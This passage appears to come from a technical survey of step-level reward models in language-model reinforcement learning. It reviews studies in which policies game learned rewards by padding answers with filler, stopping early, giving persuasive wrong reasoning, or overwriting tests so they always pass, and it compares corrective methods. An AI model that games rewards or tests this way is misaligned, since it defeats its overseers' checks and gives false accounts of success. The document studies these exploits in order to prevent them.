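The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step earns only the outcome reward. When the rewards from any step onward are added up, the later scores cancel, leaving that step's own score plus the outcome reward. RUDDER also uses differences as rewards, but in the opposite direction, rewarding a step for raising the prediction. Delta leaves the first step's score in the total, so it lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping. With the weights used here, however, a score of at most 1 cannot outweigh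 the reward of 5 for a correct answer.

With both changes, the policy reached 31.4% on MATH. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with five other Qwen models. Across the six models, the corrected step rewards beat the outcome reward alone by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points on five and did 0.4 points worse on the sixth. These figures apply when the model always picks its most likely next token. When it sampled at random, the corrected rewards did better on all six models, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Differences this small could partly be chance. The corrections clearly removed the exploit, but the corrected rewards were only a modest improvement on the outcome reward alone.

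*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists Clip and Delta as ways to stop models gaming a reward through repetition or excessive length. Models also game rewards on tasks other than solving mathematics problems. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the policy wrote critiques and earned a process reward for their similarity to critiques written by people. Late in training, it repeatedly wrote the same critique, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then changed the instructions for measuring similarity to require a check for repeated arguments first.

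### Replacing the sum with the minimum

Summing step scores can assign credit badly even when the policy adds no filler. Suppose a solution has four steps with scores of 0.8, 0.6, −0.4 and 0.5, and the third step is wrong. Without discounting, ordinary training credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores, which gives 1.5, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.5. The wrong step still gets positive credit, and the opening step, which is often just a plan, gets the most.

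*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in a real training example with three planning steps followed by six solving steps. Summed credit made the planning steps more likely and the incorrect solving steps less likely. The policy could therefore increase its reward by planning without solving anything, and it learned to do so during training.

Their method, PURE, takes the minimum instead. If w is the step with the lowest score in the solution, then

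return from step t = lowest score from step t to the end, if t ≤ w

return from step t = 0, if t > w.

In the example, the first three steps get −0.4 and the last gets 0. The steps up to and including the error become less likely, as they would after a failed answer check. The same idea was already common for choosing between finished solutions, which developers often rank by their weakest steps.

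PURE needs no new training algorithm. It replaces each score r(i) with

r(i) × exp(−r(i)/T) / (sum over all steps j of exp(−r(j)/T)),

and the algorithm adds up the results as usual. T sets how strongly the weights favour low scores. At the value of 0.1 that Cheng and colleagues used, almost all the weight falls on the worst step. The four scores become roughly 0, 0, −0.4 and 0, which add up to the intended returns.

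In a second invented example, a solution has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the policy inserts ten filler steps before the last one. The table compares the rules by total step reward, or by the mean or minimum for rules that use one.

| Rule | No filler | Ten fillers scoring 0.2 | Ten fillers scoring 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 3.0 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
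| Clip, with η = 0.5 | 0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, prove the general result for the mean and the minimum. Adding m steps with an average score of u to k steps with an average of r changes the mean by

(m / (k + m)) × (u − r),

so high-scoring padding raises it. Added steps can never raise the minimum. Shihab and Afrin caution that a policy can still raise the minimum by rewriting or removing its worst step, and that a reward model may give every wrong step a high score.

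Cheng and colleagues trained their reward model on the human labels of PRM800K, so their results concern how to use step scores rather than how to learn them from outcomes. When they trained the policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with summed step scores, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the policy averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Adding an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

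With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. It took about 30% as many updates as outcome-based training to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The final results were about equal. Training on the outcome reward alone averaged 48.3% on the five benchmarks. The paper reports 49.3% for step rewards alone, but the five scores it lists for that run also average 48.3%.

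Those figures come from the best saved copy of each policy, which favours the step rewards. At update 270, the policy trained on step rewards alone began to earn more step reward while its accuracy fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw the same thing in every run without an outcome reward.

### Wrong reasoning with high scores

In *Stop Summation*, using the minimum step reward delayed gaming but did not prevent it. Any rule for combining step rewards depends on those rewards, and a reward model may fail to detect an error.

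In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how far a policy can exploit such failures. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition for secondary-school students, with the process reward model's score as the only reward. One run used Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which predicts the chance that a solution will succeed, the same quantity that outcome labels estimate. They used its score for the last step as the reward for the whole solution.

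The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%. To find out what had improved, the researchers used GPT-4o to rephrase the policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The policy had scored 0.246 before training, so 0.169 of its 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on wording.

Rephrasing hardly changed the scores of ordinary solutions, at least with a larger Skywork model, for which the average change was −0.02. This supports the view that the language model had learned to use wording that the reward model scored highly. The other 57% of the gain remained after rephrasing, but it does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy stayed close to zero and Tiwari and colleagues describe the solutions as elaborate but flawed.

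The design made gaming easy. The policy could solve almost none of the problems, so it had few correct solutions to learn from, and no outcome reward discouraged persuasive wrong answers. The researchers also did not train a comparison policy on correct answers. The experiment shows that a step reward can rise almost independently of accuracy, but not how often this happens when the policy can solve the problems or when training also rewards correct answers.

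### Answers that stop too early

The second run in "Reward Under Attack" failed differently. Its reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for the first error, and its developers built the labels from both continuations and a language model's judgements. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 training steps the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. (The paper sums up its training runs as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, which describes this run better than the Skywork one.)

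The sentence contains no mistake. When an answer's score is the minimum of its step scores, adding a step can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, so the safest answer makes no mathematical claim.

Cheng and colleagues found even shorter answers with PURE, where the policy learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. They explain that the reward model processes text from left to right, so it scores each step without information about whether more text follows. Such replies are also unlike the solution attempts it was trained on, so its scores for them are unreliable.

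A third exploit they describe came from the training algorithm. Such algorithms usually compare each answer's reward with a baseline, such as the average reward of other answers to the same problem. One version subtracted an average for every step, so an answer with more steps lost more, even if its overall step reward was the same. The policy learned to put all its text into one step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. Calculating the baseline per token fixed this.

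Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, compared exploits of reward models trained with different labels. Their main reward model used neither human labels nor outcomes. Instead, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judged solutions in batches of about 13, and the probabilities it gave to a plus or minus sign after each step were the training signal. For comparison, the researchers trained a reward model of the same design on the same solutions with PRM800K's human labels. They then used both reward models with PURE's minimum rule, running each combination of reward and policy three times.

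On Qwen2.5-7B, the policy gamed both reward models. With the reward model trained on human labels, it began to give empty or nearly empty answers at around update 30. With the one trained without them, it began gaming at around update 100, and its answers were more sensible. For example, when asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, the policy wrote that there were two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and stopped. The reward model scored this correct but unfinished answer at 0.99.

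To test whether the labels or the training method explained the difference, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another reward model in the ordinary supervised way, but on labels produced by the unsupervised one. The policy stopped giving empty answers and instead wrote its whole solution as one long step. In the example they give, it reached the correct answer. This suggests that the labels largely determine which exploit a policy finds, and it shows that a policy can exploit the step reward and still answer correctly.

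A final correction like RUDDER's would remove the gain from stopping early, because it cancels the reward from a high prediction when the answer is wrong. But this correction requires checking every answer, which these step rewards were meant to make unnecessary.

### Adding some outcome reward

Cheng and colleagues got PURE's best results by adding an outcome reward to the learned step rewards on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems, for which they supplied the correct answers. With this addition, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B remained stable and the model averaged 53.3%, five points more than with the outcome reward alone.

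About nine tenths of that lead comes from AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 problems, where the mixed run solved 82.5% and the run with the outcome reward alone solved 60%. On the other two policies, the mixed runs led by 3.8 and 2.7 points, with gains on most benchmarks, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than the headline result suggests.

Gadetsky and colleagues tried the same mixture, but with the human-labelled reward model, all three policies still ended up giving empty or extremely short answers. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, gaming even began earlier in one mixed run than in the corresponding run on step rewards alone. The two studies used the same framework but different reward models. Gadetsky and colleagues suggest that a larger share of checked problems or a different weighting might help. Gao and colleagues' experiment shows that a larger share is not enough by itself. Every problem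 there had an outcome reward worth five times the maximum step score, but the policy still gamed the total reward because it could add any number of steps.

Outcome rewards can also be exploited. In another PURE experiment, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards in the mixed set-up and trained Qwen2.5-7B. The verifier marked no highly repetitive answers as correct for the first 360 updates, but at update 361 it began to accept some long ones. By update 365, reward and accuracy had collapsed. Giving no reward to answers that an automatic measure flagged as repetitive helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the measure missed. The fault was in the outcome measure. The step reward could in principle have detected the repetition, but its training data contained no examples of it.

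### When step rewards help

The best-known decision against process rewards came from DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Its technical report lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. According to the report, steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and their correctness is hard to judge because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. The developers also wrote that a learned process reward inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates training. They still considered such models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

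Later experiments partly support the claim that hacking is inevitable. Every PURE run on step rewards alone eventually failed, but Gadetsky and colleagues found no sign of hacking when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the unsupervised reward alone for all 532 updates. The smaller model averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% when trained on outcome rewards. The larger model's advantage over its outcome-trained version was just under two points. Models tend to learn faster from step rewards, so comparing them after a fixed number of updates favours step rewards, and the models might have learned to exploit the reward in a longer run.

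*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) presents another method that rewards good intermediate steps. It can give credit for the sound opening steps of a failed solution, so the policy can learn from a problem even when every sampled answer is wrong, which an outcome reward doesn't allow. On several reasoning benchmarks, the method beat both outcome-only training and earlier methods guided by process reward models.

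Liu and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that process reward models often help to select or search for answers, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. Good results in selection are weak evidence that a step reward is safe to train on, because selection only chooses among answers that an existing policy wrote, whereas training can move the policy towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. In the test by Gadetsky and colleagues, the human-labelled and unsupervised reward models were almost equally good at choosing the best of eight answers, with averages of 60.0% and 60.1%, but they behaved very differently as training rewards.

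Few of these experiments test rewards learned from outcomes. PURE and the supervised comparison in the work of Gadetsky and colleagues used human labels, and the unsupervised reward used neither human labels nor outcomes. The clearest tests of outcome labels are Math-Shepherd, which reported better accuracy, and the experiment by Gao and colleagues, which found a severe exploit and then small gains once the researchers limited the total reward. The studies also differ in their policies, reward models and training rules, so comparing them cannot show which kind of label is easier to game.

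In all these mathematics experiments, the researchers trained the reward model first and then froze it, so the policy could exploit the reward model's errors but could not influence its training. Freezing it also made the exploits last longer, because no new data taught it to give lower scores to emoji steps or empty answers.

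## Experiments that keep correcting the learned reward

Refitting the reward to new outcomes might have removed exploits such as the emoji steps and the empty answers, but only if it corrected the reward's errors as fast as the policy learned to exploit them. Several groups have tested refitting, most directly by comparing a frozen reward with one that the system keeps updating.

### A race between two updates

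Training moves the policy towards steps that the learned reward overrates, so those steps soon become common in new episodes. If those episodes fail, the steps lose their high scores when the reward is next refitted.

Suppose a useless trick appears in ten early episodes, nine of which succeed for other reasons, while the ordinary method succeeds 60% of the time. Under the averaging rule, the trick scores 0.9 and the ordinary method 0.6. If the policy then relies on the trick alone, six failures lower the trick's score to 9/16, or 0.56, and the ordinary method scores higher. A system that checks every episode can make this correction within one batch, but one that checks one episode in a hundred needs about 600 failures and trains the policy on the wrong score in the meantime.

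Faster labelling does not help if the exploit leaves the measured outcome unchanged. The agent that waited in the doorway and finished on the last step succeeded every time, so each refit raised the reward for waiting.

Correction also breaks down when successes become too rare, because refitting then lowers the scores of good steps along with that of the exploit. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that this limit can be sharp. They trained language models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only answers that contained all of it. Qwen2-7B produced the quotation 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.5% and reached only 10%, while Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 samples, before or after training. These runs had no learned reward, but a reward learner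 fitted to the same outcomes would have had just as few successes to learn from.

### Frozen rewards in games and on robots

Early experiments used rewards learned from people's judgements instead of episode returns. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of an agent's behaviour and fitted a reward to their choices. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, instead of throughout, the agents sometimes behaved bizarrely. In the video game Pong, an agent learned how to avoid losing points but not how to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

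A year later, in *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues froze reward models from finished runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In some games the learned reward rose while the true score stayed low. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent kept moving towards a key without picking it up. The reward models had learned from the first agents' behaviour, which did not cover everything the new agents could do.

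A similar problem arises when robots are trained with a success classifier, which predicts from a camera image whether a task is complete. The policy may find a state that the classifier wrongly classifies as success. VICE (variational inverse control with events), which Fu, Singh and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps adding the states that the policy visits to the classifier's negative examples, so the states it exploits are soon labelled as failures.

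But VICE does not check whether the robot succeeded, so real successes become negative examples too. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the best estimate for a state is

frequency among success examples / (frequency among success examples + frequency among the policy's states).

If a position of the robot's arm makes up 10% of the success examples, the classifier scores it 1 as long as the policy never reaches it, and 0.5 once it makes up 10% of the policy's states. The score of a false success that appears in none of the examples falls to 0 as soon as the policy visits it. Real success still scores higher, but by half as much. In 2019 Singh, Yang and colleagues described a successor to VICE in which the robot also asks a person to label some of the states that the classifier rates highest. Those labels let the classifier distinguish real successes from false ones.

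### Step rewards from graded answers

Continual refitting is harder with step rewards for language models, because new step labels take a lot of work to produce. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) estimate that inferring these labels from outcomes takes about ten times as many sampled answers as grading complete answers. Their method, PRIME, avoids step labels by training a model to predict whether whole answers are correct and deriving a reward for each token from that model. The idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024).

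The derivation starts with two copies of one language model. One stays fixed as the reference, and the other becomes the reward model. The score of an answer *y* is

score(y) = β × log(P_reward(y) / P_reference(y)),

where P is the probability that each copy gives to the answer and β sets the scale. The predicted chance that the answer is correct is 1/(1 + exp(−score)), and training adjusts the reward model to make these predictions match the verifier's verdicts.

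A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm splits the score into a sum. Each token's share becomes its reward:

reward for token t = β × log(P_reward(token t | earlier tokens) / P_reference(token t | earlier tokens)).

If β = 1 and the reward model gives the three tokens of an answer 2, 0.5 and 4 times their reference probabilities, the token rewards are 0.69, −0.69 and 1.39. Their sum, 1.39, corresponds to an 80% chance that the answer is correct. If the verifier rejects the answer, the update lowers the sum, but the verdict doesn't identify which token was at fault. The reward model has to learn this from many answers with different tokens.

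The running total after each token also works as a prediction. It equals

β × log(average of exp(score/β)),

where the average covers all the ways in which the reference model might finish the answer. This resembles RUDDER's predicted return, although it gives extra weight to the best continuations. The identity holds however poorly the reward model predicts correctness, so it does not make the token rewards accurate.

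In the main experiments, the policy writes four answers to each problem and a verifier grades them. The system computes token rewards, refits the reward model on the same graded answers, and trains the policy on the outcome reward plus the token rewards. Refitting therefore takes extra computation but no extra labels. A training step took 680 seconds, compared with 531 seconds when training on outcomes alone. Because the two copies start out identical, every token reward is zero at first and the policy has nothing to exploit.

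Cui and colleagues describe the token rewards as potential-based shaping, which normally leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That guarantee does not apply here because the final potential is the answer's score, which differs between answers and stays in the total reward. In the example, a wrong answer with a score of 1.39 receives a total reward of 1.39, while a correct answer with a score of 0 receives only its outcome reward of 1. PRIME therefore depends on refitting the learned reward to remove such errors.

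To test whether a reward model needs continual updates, Cui and colleagues trained a separate one, EurusPRM, on 500,000 additional examples. They froze its parameters in one run and kept updating them in another. During training, they paired correct and incorrect answers and measured how often the reward model told them apart. The frozen model started with high accuracy but gradually got worse as the policy changed. The updated model became more accurate, and the policy trained with it also earned more outcome reward. The paper plots these results without stating the values.

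A third version started from the policy's own initial model, with no prior reward training, and did better than EurusPRM. Cui and colleagues suggest that this is because the reward model learned only from the current policy's answers. The reward model's size mattered much less. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, reward models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave average accuracies of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%. Training the reward model on the current policy's answers may help more here than starting with a more capable one.

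PRIME's best-known results compare it with training on outcomes alone, so they don't show how much updating the learned reward contributed. After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, against 36.9% for the same algorithm without token rewards. With three other algorithms, it led by 1.7 to 3.6 points. In an 800-step run, accuracy kept rising and PRIME stayed ahead.

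### Training the policy and its judge together

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for one run with a frozen reward model and another in which the Cooper method updated the model after every batch. The reward model scores whole answers instead of steps, comparing each with a known reference answer.

The updates rely on Math-Verify, a rule-based answer checker, only when it accepts an answer, because its rejections are less reliable. On a test set, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were correct. But 204 of the answers it rejected, or 28%, were also correct, often written in a format it didn't expect. Treating every rejected answer as a failure would therefore train the reward model to score many correct answers as wrong. Cooper instead takes a response whose answer the checker accepts, has a language model rewrite it to end in a wrong answer, and trains the reward model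 to score the original higher.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, average accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B, average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The table averages five mathematics benchmarks. For the frozen Qwen run, the paper gives an average of 38.9%, but the five scores listed average 29.2%. With the frozen model, the Qwen policy's reward jumped to nearly 1.0 and its accuracy collapsed at around step 120. With updates, the reward stayed at about 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. The updates prevented the collapse, but they beat the simple checker by only half a point.

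The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test stayed within half a percentage point of 89.7% during the updates. The frozen model had scored 89.4% on the same test before training began. Such a test evidently cannot show whether a reward model will withstand training.

Cooper also departs from the usual explanation of why correction works, because its negative examples are altered copies of correct answers rather than the policy's own exploits. The two answers in a pair may differ little except in their reasoning and conclusion, so training on them might make the reward model respond to correctness rather than style. Hong and colleagues did not test this separately or compare their negatives with real exploits.

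Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, go further and use one model as both policy and judge. For open-ended requests, the model writes eight answers and then scores them, and the scores become the rewards. Its judging improves through separate practice on answers that people or other models have already ranked. The reward for this practice is

(pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

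If the judge ranks three answers and puts one of the three pairs in the wrong order, it earns (2 − 1)/3, or 1/3. For the first 100 steps, the model trains only on these rankings and on problems with checkable answers. It then begins to reward its own open-ended answers.

On Qwen2.5-7B, URPO scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, compared with 42.2 for training with a separate frozen judge. It also averaged higher on mathematics, at 35.7% compared with 32.7%. The model needed the rankings to judge well. A version trained without them scored 62.4 on a test of judging, while the versions trained with them scored 84.7 or more.

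Lu and colleagues did not test for gaming directly. The model uses the same parameters to write answers and to judge them, so training it to write answers also changes how it judges them. This creates a feedback loop, but the model has no direct incentive to steer it because the method does not reward the model for giving its own answers high scores. The ranked answers limit how far the judging can drift, but only for errors that the rankings reveal.

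### Penalties for exploits as they appear

Some tasks have no verifier that could supply fresh outcomes. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, studied two of them, clinical counselling and creative writing. Their reward models predicted which of two responses people would prefer. The method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model frozen and changes the total reward:

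total reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for undesirable patterns that training is reinforcing. It can propose one new penalty each time. A second language model checks every response for the currently penalised behaviours, and the system drops a penalty when no response in the sample triggers it.

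| | Counselling, best | Counselling, late in training | Writing, best | Writing, late in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

These scores come from separate benchmarks, with 200 training steps per run. Training on the reward model alone raised reward-model scores but made the responses worse. About 60% of counselling replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Under Dynalize, "Okay" openings also became more common until a penalty specifically targeted them, so the method corrects exploits only after they appear.

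The main judge for the counselling benchmark was the same model that proposed the penalties, which could have favoured Dynalize. With a different judge, Kimi-K3, the late scores were 4.05 and 3.59, so Dynalize's advantage does not depend on using the same model for both roles.

### Letting the final answer decide

Clay and colleagues took another approach in a second experiment, on a single problem from the 2025 AIME competition. They wrote five milestones for the solution, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. A language model checked which ones an answer reached, but the final result could override the milestones:

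- The correct answer, 117, earned 1.
- The answer 118, a known near miss, earned 0.6.
- Any other answer earned the sum of its milestones, at most 0.6.

The system then subtracted 0.3 if a failed answer repeated itself and 0.5 if it lacked the required format, but the total could not fall below 0. Repeating an early milestone therefore could not earn more than solving the problem. An answer that reached the first three milestones and then repeated itself earned nothing.

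Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem 3.9% of the time before training. Training on the final answer alone raised this to 10.2%, and training with the milestone reward raised it to 92.2%. The milestones came from people who knew the solution, and the reward never changed during training. Clay and colleagues did not run the experiment without the penalties, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

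Earlier training had suppressed the correct answer in one version of the model. With the milestone reward, this version's average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem. Clay and colleagues interpret this as partial learning. But 0.6 is also the most that a wrong answer can earn, and a policy that always answered 118 in the right format would earn exactly that. The override gives success the highest reward, but a policy that cannot find the correct answer can still converge on wrong answers that earn a high reward.

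### What the remedies require

| Method | What it needs | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VICE | Examples of success | Real successes also count as failures |
| PRIME | A verdict on every answer used for refitting | Exploits that the verifier accepts |
| Cooper | Reference answers and a checker that rarely accepts wrong ones | Exploits unlike the altered answers |
| URPO | Ranked answers | Errors that the rankings do not reveal |
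| Dynalize | A model that can recognise bad patterns | Exploits that the model overlooks or has not yet seen |
| Outcome override | The correct answer for every problem | Partial rewards for failures |

PRIME is the closest fit to the problem of learning step rewards from returns, because training already includes the outcome verdicts it needs. In PURE, by contrast, outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems changed the policy's reward, but the reward model stayed frozen. PRIME's verdicts are harder to obtain when an episode takes hours or when only a person can judge the result. Cooper and URPO can score answers that a simple rule cannot, but both still need outside information to keep the evaluator accurate.

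Dynalize can start from a description of the exploit instead of thousands of labelled examples, so it can respond quickly. But each penalty covers only the described behaviour, whereas a refitted reward may generalise to related exploits.

### Whether correction only moves the exploit

Correcting the learned reward might replace an obvious exploit with one that is harder to notice. The shared blind spots that Wang and colleagues hypothesize would be an example. Refitting works only against exploits that lower the measured outcome, so repeated correction could favour those that leave it unchanged.

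Baldo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that new exploits appear. They used responses from the counselling runs to build about 15,000 pairs, each matching a high-scoring response that triggered no penalty with one that triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 training examples and retrained the reward model. A new policy trained on this model still improved on the benchmark at first, then got worse while its reward kept rising. Its exploits were mostly different from the earlier ones. Retraining barely changed the reward model's accuracy on its test set, which went from 78.5% to 78.6%.

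However, the researchers retrained the reward model only once and then froze it again, so the experiment does not show what continual correction would do. The new exploits were also not clearly harder to spot, since Dynalize's language model found and described them too. The reward was learned from preferences, with no verifier to reject a bad response.

In both PRIME and Cooper, accuracy on separate problems with known answers improved while the reward model kept changing. This is evidence against an exploit that produced many wrong answers, which would have lowered accuracy. But accuracy alone would not reveal padding, faulty reasoning or a whole solution written as one step, because all of these can accompany a correct answer.

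Old exploits could also return. A reward learner that discards old episodes may lose the evidence against an exploit that the policy has stopped using. Dynalize likewise removes a penalty once the behaviour disappears from its sample, and would have to rediscover the penalty if the behaviour came back. Keeping some examples of past exploits would guard against this, but the learner would have more data to train on.

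To find exploits that leave the answer correct, researchers would have to check the individual step rewards. Cui and colleagues measured how well their reward model distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, which depends only on the sum of the token rewards. Moving 0.5 of reward from a useful token to a useless one leaves that sum unchanged, so the reward model could score well on this test and still train the policy to write useless steps.

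## Tests and production reports where the outcome measure is faulty

When a system counts episodes that contain an exploit as successes, refitting the step reward to new outcomes only confirms the exploit.

### How false successes reach the steps

Suppose an agent repairs software, and an episode counts as a success when all the tests pass. In this invented example, 50 of the 90 recorded episodes are successes. In 40 of those the agent fixed the bug, and in the other 10 it overwrote the tests with ones that always pass. The 40 failures were all honest attempts.

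The averaging rule assigns a step reward of 10/10, or 1, to overwriting the tests and 40/80, or 0.5, to editing the faulty code. Overwriting the tests is worthless to the user but gets twice the reward of editing the code. Both numbers match the recorded outcomes exactly, so the reward learner itself has made no error.

These averages don't depend on how often the policy takes the shortcut, but the credit does under a rule like RUDDER's, which rewards changes in the predicted return. Suppose every episode starts with the agent reading the bug report. The prediction at that point equals the overall rate of recorded success, 50/90 or 0.56. Overwriting the tests raises it to 1, for a reward of 0.44, and starting on the code lowers it to 0.5, for a reward of −0.06. The table shows the rewards if the system refits the predictor as the policy takes the shortcut more often.

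| Episodes with the shortcut | Recorded success | Real success | Reward for reading the report | Reward for overwriting the tests | Reward for editing the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 9 | 56% | 44% | 0.56 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| 1 in 2 | 75% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 9 in 10 | 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.45 |

The reward for overwriting the tests shrinks, but the reward for honest work shrinks by the same amount, so overwriting still earns 0.5 more. Most of the credit ends up on a harmless opening step. The shrinking reward could look like a correction, and a developer who searched for exploits among the steps with the highest rewards would find this one harder to spot as it became more common.

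The step rewards still add up to the recorded return, so the theorem about exact redistribution holds and the optimal policy is unchanged. But that policy is to overwrite the tests every time, because overwriting them is the most reliable way to pass.

Suppose reviewers spot-check episodes, catch a share *q* of the overwritten tests, and mark those episodes as failures. The shortcut's average return falls to 1 − *q*. If honest attempts succeed with probability *p*, they earn more than the shortcut only when *q* exceeds 1 − *p*. In the example, catching just over half is enough, but on problems that the agent solves honestly only 5% of the time, reviewers would have to catch more than 95%.

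### When honest success is rare

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tested how two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, are affected when they rarely succeed honestly. The models wrote solutions to programming problems and earned a reward of 0.5 if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. They could also rewrite the test function, although no prompt suggested it.

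For about ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because the new tests contained cases that their own solutions failed. They then mostly tried to solve the problems. After about step 25, they went back to replacing the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail, and this behavior soon dominated training. Both models showed this pattern in all five runs.

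On easier problems, Phi kept solving honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still went back to rewriting. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models switched to the exploit. This is good evidence that scarce reward for honest solutions encourages the switch, regardless of how difficult the problems are. The reward was fixed and applied to whole solutions, but if a step reward had been fitted to the later episodes, most of the "successes" it was fitted to would have come from print statements.

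Wu and Tang's remedy uses information that the faulty outcome measure lacks. They used pairs of ordinary sentences to find a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to taking shortcuts. During training, the system reduced the credit for attempts that scored above average on this direction. This suppressed the exploit more robustly than altering the activations while the model was writing. They acknowledge that restricting access to the tests would usually be simpler.

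### A task with a known true reward

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could calculate the true reward of each answer, which nobody can do with most faulty measures. A small access-control program uses a list of rules to allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can check them all. A language model receives the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

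A set of features is sufficient if fixing them guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. It is a minimal reason if no feature can be left out. The true reward compares the features that an explanation cites with these minimal reasons:

precision = cited features that belong to some minimal reason / all cited features

recall = largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation cites

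true reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The system subtracts penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Suppose three features form the only minimal reason, and an explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones. Its precision is 3/8, its recall is 1, and its true reward is 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues then built flawed verifiers. A "sufficiency" verifier measured how far the cited features determined the decision, so an explanation that cited everything got full marks. A recall-only verifier also did not penalize irrelevant citations, and an outcome-only verifier checked only the word "allowed" or "blocked". Other versions misread features at random, confused similar features, lacked one of the rules, or relied on another language model to identify the cited features.

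#### Selection error

Before training, the researchers measured each verifier's selection error. This is the share of pairs, among explanations with different true rewards, in which the verifier scores the worse explanation higher, with a tie counting as half an error. If three explanations have true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 and the verifier scores them 0.9, 1 and 0.3, it ranks one of the three pairs wrongly, so its selection error is 0.33. If it gives all three the same score, all three pairs are ties and the error is 0.5.

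On purpose-written texts, the selection error was 0.504 for the outcome-only verifier and 0.208 for the sufficiency verifier. The outcome-only verifier could not distinguish good reasons from bad ones, because both usually accompany the right decision. A verifier that lacked one important rule got 10% of all possible decisions wrong, but its selection error was only 0.042. A raw error rate can therefore poorly predict how much damage a measure will do in training.

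Step rewards that add up exactly to the verifier's score rank complete episodes just as the verifier does, so they have the same selection error. Approximate methods add their own errors, which may make the ranking better or worse.

#### What training did

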